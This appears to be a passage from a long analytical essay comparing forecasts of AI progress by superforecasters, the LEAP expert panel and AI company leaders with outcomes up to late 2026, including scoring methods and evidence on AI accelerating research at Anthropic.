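The AI experts did better on all four outcomes, giving them two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups' forecasts were still too low. For a test score, the percentage is presumably the probability a group gave to a result at least that high. An unbiased group would forecast too high about as often as too low, so these percentages would average about 50% over many questions.

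The groups seem to have differed in how likely they thought rapid progress was. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the institute had reported little or no difference between their forecasts for the three tests in 2030. Two groups can give similar central forecasts while one gives more probability to the high end of the range, which is where the results fell.

Four questions provide little evidence, especially when all four outcomes have the same cause. Language models improved much faster in 2022 than most people expected, and anyone who didn't anticipate this was likely to get all four wrong. The results are therefore closer to one test than to four, which matters when using these probabilities to weight the two groups.

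A forecast about spending supports the same conclusion. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters estimated spending on the largest AI training run at $35 million, and experts of all kinds estimated $60 million. By July 2023, a leak cited by Alexander had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The experts had the level about right for that date, but they expected spending to grow by only 6% to 20% a year, while the research group Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. This error reflects the same surprise about language models, though, because companies spent the money on them.

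Outside AI, the experts had no such advantage. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

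This makes the experts' lead on AI harder to interpret. They may have understood language models better, or specialists may expect more progress than generalists do, in which case they will be more accurate only when a technology advances quickly. Two climate questions aren't enough to show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to attribute the experts' lead entirely to better understanding.

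Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 to expect muddled results, perhaps with the experts ahead on AI, and that is roughly what happened. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to dropping from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

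The typical individual forecaster did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change scores well on such questions, but it would have been a bad way to forecast the olympiad, where AI had never won gold.

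Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the groups. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. For most subjects, consulting many forecasters therefore matters more than choosing between the two groups. AI is a partial exception, because a median cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low, and nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress.

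### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range views to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason is that worried and unworried participants made similar short-range forecasts. Karger compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, and found few near-term questions on which their medians differed much. Avital Morris, writing with the institute after the tournament, points out that if two people expect the same things to happen by 2030 and disagree only about 2100, what happens by 2030 can't show which of them is right. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line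 from an exponential curve near its start.

Long-range risk also depends on factors that test scores don't measure, such as whether governments regulate AI, whether developers can make it safe and whether people choose to use dangerous systems. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.38%. When the institute asked them to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, their estimate rose only to 1%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. A superforecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the speed of AI and, by their own estimates, have little reason to become much more worried.

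The later project with 22 participants produced a similar result. The worried side put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. They then looked for questions due to resolve by 2030 that would change their minds, but estimated that the best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Yet both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed far more about the consequences of such systems than about whether anyone would build them this century.

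The accuracy scores pool forecasts about nuclear weapons, bioweapons, energy and AI, so a participant could score well overall while badly misjudging AI. A separate accuracy score for AI would be very noisy because there were only a handful of AI questions.

These correlations all concern forecasts of risk rather than timelines, so they don't show whether the more accurate participants expected AGI sooner or later than the rest. They do undermine the argument that the superforecasters' general record is a reason to trust their 2060 date. That record comes from short-range questions, and even within the tournament, short-range accuracy didn't indicate who was right on the longest-range questions. The same problem applies to trusting the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction because they forecast MATH and MMLU results more accurately.

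The AI results bear more directly on dates. A system that matches people across most cognitive work must be able to do mathematics and understand long texts. The superforecasters gave olympiad gold by mid-2025 a 2.3% chance, and they presumably had later dates for AGI partly because they expected those abilities to take longer. Now that AI has these abilities, both groups should move their dates earlier, and the superforecasters should probably move theirs further. How much further is unclear, because the conference researchers' errors suggest that mathematics was easier for AI than some physical work, so early success in mathematics may be a poor guide to when other abilities will follow.

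The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. If he does by then, the superforecasters' forecast of 1% will get a logarithmic penalty of 4.61 and the AI experts' 9% a penalty of 2.41. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09, so the two groups' scores on the question will differ very little.

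## The expert panel that has forecast AI since 2025

Only five AI specialists answered the 2022 tournament's main question about AGI, and they did so before ChatGPT came out. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. The same people answer five or six questions about once a month. They also return to some old questions, so the institute can see who has changed their mind, which is hard to do in surveys that recruit mostly new respondents each time.

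### Who is on the panel

The 339 experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. To find the experts, Murphy and colleagues compiled lists that grew to about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the remaining experts seem to have joined because someone already invited recommended them.

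Only 7% of the people on the lists took part, so they may not be typical. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, under a broad definition that included anyone working on AI safety. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The team gave extra weight to underrepresented groups, and the results hardly changed. This weighting adjusts only for the traits the team measured, so the lab employees who took part may still think differently from those who didn't.

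The institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the early surveys, about twice as long as the median expert. Prizes are easy to award when a question has a measurable answer, such as a test score, but for some vaguer questions the institute treats the panel's own later opinion as the answer. This practice caused a dispute over the first survey and affects how to read the panel's AGI forecast.

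### Small differences between groups

In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues identified 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. They made 408 pairwise comparisons between the four kinds of expert on these forecasts. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would do so by chance even if the groups agreed perfectly. The forecasts don't show the skepticism about AI that economists are known for, or the optimism that industry employees are known for.

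The result is weaker evidence about company insiders, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The tests could also have missed moderate differences between groups this small.

Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of forecasts. They expected slower progress in 26% and faster progress in 4%. One of the largest gaps was over self-driving taxis. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic only about drug discovery, where they expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of recently approved drugs by 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

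The public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts and faster progress in 21%. This disagreement looks much bigger than the one between experts and superforecasters partly because of sample size. With over a thousand members of the public, a test can detect differences it would miss with 60 superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues also measured how much the groups' answers overlapped. Their figures imply that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, and faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

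People within each group disagreed much more than the groups did with each other. A quarter of the experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81%. In 2025, these expert groups would have given similar forecasts, even though two experts from the same group could have given very different ones.

### The three scenarios for 2030

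The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

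In November 2025 the institute published the answers as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, objected to both the scenarios and this way of reporting the answers. The pseudonymous blogger titotal developed the second objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

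Bouchard objected that respondents could not answer "none of these" to the scenarios, so someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to treat it as the closest match. Bouchard thought many experts would expect less, because even forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The label "slow" might also have led respondents to treat an ambitious forecast as the minimum.

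Sceptics could still answer the question without a fourth option by choosing the closest scenario. But the answers can't show how many experts expected almost no progress, or whether the labels influenced people. The institute could test the labels' influence by describing the same scenarios without them. In mathematics, at least, the slow scenario was not too ambitious, because AI had gone beyond it by the autumn of 2026.

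The second objection is more serious. The share of a panel that will choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. Using figures adapted from titotal's example, suppose she expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to report it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

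0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If a panellist with the same opinion of her colleagues forecast a 23% share, she must have thought rapid progress only about 4% likely. If she expected the panel to judge perfectly, the same forecast would mean she thought it 23% likely. The published figure doesn't show which of these beliefs led to it.

Some respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question. The public may have been confused too, since on average they gave the rapid scenario 26%, more than the experts did, although they expected slower progress on most other questions.

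The institute asked in this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, and a vote of the panel gives researchers something definite to score. Karger also argued that the method separates one stubborn panellist's opinion from what that person thinks other experts will conclude. But titotal thought it was still important to ask each expert directly what they believed, and that the institute could have added a second question for scoring.

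The institute corrected its paper, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the main findings had other support. That seems right for the finding that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do, which the panel's later AGI dates also support. But the 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, and articles written before the correction may still present it as one.

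### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

The 2050 date mentioned at the start comes from the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a limit on cost.

The standard is how professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people become more productive by using AI. The word "every" makes the definition demanding, because the date is delayed if AI lags in even one occupation.

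The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is a better estimate of the unconditional median than 2050, although it combines medians that may come from different people.

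All these dates are for agreement that AGI exists, which could come well after AGI itself. To be confident that a system met the definition, panellists would need evidence about its work in every office-based profession. They would also have to agree on what the evidence showed, and they already interpret recent progress differently. In the early surveys, one expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress, while another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense". If the median expert assumed that convincing a majority would take five years, a forecast of agreement in 2050 would imply AGI in 2045.

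Agreement could also come too early if panellists were impressed by a system and didn't check it against the definition. A delay seems more likely to me because the definition covers so many occupations, but the survey didn't ask panellists how long a delay they expected. LEAP is a three-year project and its experts' average age is about 40, so a vote in 2065 would need a largely different panel. Panellists answering the AGI question are therefore forecasting what a hypothetical group would decide in a vote that may never happen.

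Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. This gap means little because the experts' middle range covers 26 years. Its direction is more interesting, because superforecasters had expected slower progress than AI experts did in 2022, and slightly slower progress than the panel's experts did in 2025.

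Superforecasters also expected AI to improve faster at software tasks than experts or the public did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

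The experts' forecasts on this measure are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, the best model could handle tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to more than double in eight months, to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching eight hours would then take only slightly more than another doubling, yet the experts expected it in 2030, at least three years later. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Either many experts expected progress to slow sharply just after 2026, or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

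Superforecasters had changed their minds more than the experts had since 2025. In the first and eighth surveys, panellists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

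Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, but they still expected slightly less impact. Expecting AGI sooner evidently did not lead them to expect larger effects from AI overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and other harms. The tenth, which ended on 7 July 2026, covered benefits. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute reports that the median expert thought rapid AI progress by 2030 would bring economic growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, compared with about 2% in recent decades. These experts therefore expect the economy to respond gradually even if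 AI advances quickly.

Neither survey seems to have repeated the AGI question. The panel therefore gave its 2050 and 2047 dates before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and might give earlier ones now.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as questions resolve, but as of December 2026 it doesn't appear to have published a full set of scores. In October 2026, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of the forecasts with outcomes. The table combines his figures with the institute's. "Experts" and "public" refer to each group's median answer.

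| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average in all groups | 53% by the end of 2025 |
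| Longest software tasks completed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% in most forecasts | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The best score was 19% when the panel first forecast it. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of a score of at least 90% by the end of 2030, which Murphy and colleagues call saturation. AI passed that level more than four years before then.

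An expert whose median was 75% could still have thought a score above 90% quite possible, so the experts as a group didn't necessarily give saturation a 23% chance. But the median forecast was far too low for the date when AI scored above 90%. Many experts with low forecasts had argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores would soon level off.

Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard competitive-programming problems, were wrong in a similar way. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the panel's average, but the best model scored more than twice that a year early. On both tests, the differences between groups were small compared with the error.

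Panellists explained their forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, so their reasoning can now be compared with what happened. According to the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), many panellists with high forecasts pointed to a claim that the head of Google DeepMind made in January 2025. He said that his company, working with a team of mathematicians, might need only 12 to 18 months to solve one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those panellists were right about the problem, but OpenAI published the solution, and it came slightly later than he had suggested.

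Those who gave low forecasts generally dismissed the DeepMind claim or didn't mention it. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Several believed that current kinds of AI could not be creative enough and that researchers would need new architectures. Others noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began.

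This last argument takes an outside view in Kahneman's original sense. If someone solves a problem once every 25 years on average, the chance that someone solves another within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from the survey in late summer 2025, that gives about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. The first two, near-term forecasts almost exactly match the historical base rate. This may be a coincidence, because many panellists with high forecasts ignored that rate. The base rate failed because it came from a time when people worked on the problems without capable AI, so it didn't reflect how much AI could add.

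Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to this question, so choosing a different group would not have helped, but choosing an expert who gave a higher probability would have. A quarter of the experts gave at most a 3% chance by the end of 2027, while a tenth gave about 45% or more. Because the event happened, the logarithmic score gives a 3% forecast a penalty of 3.51 and a 45% forecast a penalty of 0.80. The experts at 45% thought the event fifteen times as likely as those at 3%, so the outcome counts heavily in their favour. It would take more questions to show whether they understood AI better or were just more enthusiastic about it.

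Todd was among those who did badly here. He forecast 7%, despite having been more optimistic than most panellists about FrontierMath, because he had expected AI to find it much harder to produce new ideas than to solve problems with known answers. Many of the low forecasters made the same distinction, and one mathematician wrote that these problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes. He names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

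The official score could still depend on the wording. Some panellists with low forecasts noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so they thought a yes by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became. They were forecasting the award, although the question was about solving the problem. If the Forecasting Research Institute did wait for the award, the 2027 question would resolve as no, but the 2030 question could still resolve as yes.

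The forecasts for METR's software tasks were out of date almost immediately. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could handle 3.1-hour tasks, already close to what all three groups expected for the end of the year. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

The result for AI-assisted work is less informative. The institute gave panellists a starting figure of 2% of US work hours for late 2024, so their forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 implied that AI use would double. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the true starting point was 4.1%, use grew by about 40% to reach 5.7%, and the panellists expected too much growth from too low a base.

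Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected, passing their end-of-year forecast by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, though he says the result could still fall within the range he gave.

The comparisons for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems favour optimists because the deadlines have not passed. This hardly matters for the questions about LiveCodeBench Pro, software tasks and revenue, whose deadlines are weeks away, or for the question about AI-assisted work, whose deadline has passed. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, so the table is not a random sample of the panel's work. But the errors on mathematics and coding tests are too large to be explained by unexpired deadlines and Todd's selection alone.

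Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. The panel may therefore understand how slowly businesses change better than how fast AI improves. Its forecasts for self-driving taxis will test this more directly. The experts and superforecasters gave clearly different answers for both 2027 and 2030, so the taxi results will be among the first to show which group was closer where the two disagreed.

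## Company leaders and staff as forecasters

The panel's industry members made forecasts similar to those of its other experts, but the people who run the leading AI companies have predicted far earlier dates. The best-known forecasts come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. These leaders mostly make their forecasts in interviews, in loose wording and often without a probability, so grading them takes more judgement than scoring a panel's forecasts.

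### Dated predictions and their outcomes

Amodei's words in the table come mainly from two interview transcripts, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025) and Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (early 2026). Altman's two research goals appear in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Most of the other quotations come from a yearly list by Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata. The prediction about agents is a paraphrase from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions with some help from AI models.

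| Made | By | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Musk | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Missed |
| 2025 | Musk | Superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | Not yet, with under four weeks left |
| 2025 | Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| 2025 | Altman | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | Open until January 2029 |
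| October 2025 | Altman | An "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| October 2025 | Altman | A "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Took about 18 months at Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Amodei | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | Not by then, even at Anthropic |
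| March 2025 | Amodei | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in two to four years, at 70 to 80% confidence | Open until March 2029 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open |
| Early 2026 | Amodei | End-to-end coding in "one or two years" | Open until early 2028 |
| 2025 | Hassabis | AI that invents its own scientific conjectures is "probably like 3-5 years away" | Open until about 2030 |
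| 2025 | Hassabis | "maybe we can cure all disease", within a decade or so | Open until about 2035 |

Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". AI has now reached some famous mathematical results before any mathematician did, but that doesn't make it better than people at everything. In September 2026, OpenAI still relied on people to choose its research priorities.

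The research intern is harder to judge because OpenAI supplied both the definition and the measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. Success rates had risen, but over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. That is compatible with the definition, which has people directing the work, but it is weak evidence about tasks lasting several days. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, was more emphatic, telling The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

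Insiders have also been too cautious. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but its AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

Judging staff forecasts depends just as much on interpretation. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about three hours at 80%. His forecast was right if a 50% success rate is enough, but if an employer would require 80%, the model fell short of eight hours by more than half.

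### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the 90% forecast while answering a question about jobs, and he didn't say whose code he meant. He said programmers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, but that AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the forecast in October 2025, about a month after its six months had run out. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he counted only code that Anthropic had merged, or added to the shared files that other employees use, and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of it. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and perhaps the company as a whole had too, if one counts scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

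Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May. According to a footnote, company leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The company's October 2026 filing for its share sale reported that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. "Contributions" may not mean quite the same as merged code, but the trend is clearly upward.

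Amodei's 90% forecast did worse for software in general. In autumn 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI had generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but even if the estimate were much too low, the true share would still be below 90%.

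| Code counted | AI's share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic teams, or all its code including throwaway scripts | Around 90% by October 2025 | Roughly on time |
| Code merged or contributed across Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026, over 90% in September 2026 | About a year late |
| Production code everywhere | 20 to 25% in autumn 2025 | Badly missed |

It is much less clear what share of software in general is now written by machines. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where programmers store most of the world's software projects, handled about one billion saved changes in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people still made as many changes a week as people and machines together averaged in 2025, they would account for only about 7% of the new total, and machines for more than 90%. But saved changes vary enormously in size, and many of the new ones may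 belong to projects that nobody uses, so these figures can't establish the machine share of production code.

I think the broad reading fits the original answer better, because the conversation was about jobs across the economy. Greenblatt judged the forecast by Anthropic's code and called that the charitable interpretation. One LessWrong commenter doubted that it was, because companies doing routine programming might use AI for a larger share of their code than a research company would.

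Amodei's later comments made the forecast harder to grade. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Moments later, when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he narrowed the claim to many teams. Journalists used the first answer, as in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In early 2026 he told Patel that the forecast had come true at Anthropic, without mentioning the narrower claim. This troubled Greenblatt more than the original error did.

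Amodei's error was modest. Greenblatt read Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. On that reading, and counting merged code at Anthropic, Amodei gets a Brier penalty of 0.42 and a logarithmic penalty of 1.05. The median panel expert gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 and gets a logarithmic penalty of 2.30. These are single questions of different kinds, but they show that a forecaster can be penalised more for being too sceptical than for being a year too early.

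The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up work. Greenblatt guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double at a company where AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei agreed with Patel that the share of code was "a very weak criterion".

### How late the predictions arrive

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders were almost the only forecasters who had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that they had been only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that events they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

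Several cases fit Todd's range. OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule. Hassabis suggested in January 2025 that his company might need 12 to 18 months to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI solved one after 20 months. AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code 18 months after Amodei's forecast, which is at the limit of Todd's range if we take the forecast as six months and outside it if we take it as three.

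AI Forecast Ledger makes the leaders look much worse. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, including one each by Amodei, Altman and Musk, all of which it marked as missed. The only prediction it marked as correct was a bet on olympiad gold by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger checks whether an event happened by the deadline, while Todd considers how long it took. A government deciding when to prepare would care more about the length of the delay, but an investor who had bought shares because of the predicted date might prefer the ledger's test.

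Neither assessment uses a fair sample. The ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. Taylor warns that her list has a similar problem, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Todd chose his cases after seeing what happened. Many leaders' statements are also vague enough for a friendly reader to find some sense in which they came true.

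Measuring delays introduces a further bias. A delay can be calculated only after the predicted event has happened, so the average excludes the worst forecasts. Musk's prediction for 2025, for example, will be included only if AI becomes smarter than any human. Todd's range of six to 18 months therefore probably understates the leaders' delays.

Applying the rule to AGI requires an assumption about whether delays grow with the length of the forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would arrive in about 21 to 24 months. If leaders' forecasts slip by up to 12 months regardless of length, it would arrive between late 2026 and early 2028. If events take up to three times as long as promised, it could arrive as late as early 2031. We can't tell from six-month promises which assumption is right. I would use the wider range, because a mistake about the rate of progress causes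 a larger error in a longer forecast.

### What insiders can see

Staff at these companies use models before the public does, know what the next training runs will involve and can see how much work AI is doing. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every human workday. Outsiders usually learn such figures months later, if at all.

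METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test so far of whether this information matters. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets and the company's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its AI free for the analysis.

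METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found this score rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

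Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe the gaps. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest, including its main reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

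Access changed what well-informed people believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. That argument is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included. Company leaders had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and on this question they were closer to the truth than many careful outsiders.

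Employees' impressions of their own productivity deserve more suspicion. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much more they produced with AI. Their median answer was four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By autumn, staff were informally reporting about twelve times as much.

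Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough check on the staff's figure of twelve. AI progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If that computing power stays on its old path, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easier ideas running out raises the estimate to about ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but it starts from benchmark progress, so its rough agreement with the staff's figure is some evidence that they aren't simply fooling themselves.

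Insiders know the present better than anyone else, and probably the next year too, but they have no private data about 2030. Their forecasts for the end of the decade still depend on whether the acceleration continues.

### Money and the selection of believers

The obvious reason to discount leaders' forecasts is that their companies need money. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June 2026. That same month, the company published *When AI builds itself*, which presented evidence that AI was accelerating its research. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon automate research than for one that sells a useful coding tool. Greenblatt also notes that Anthropic has an incentive to claim that its past predictions were basically right.

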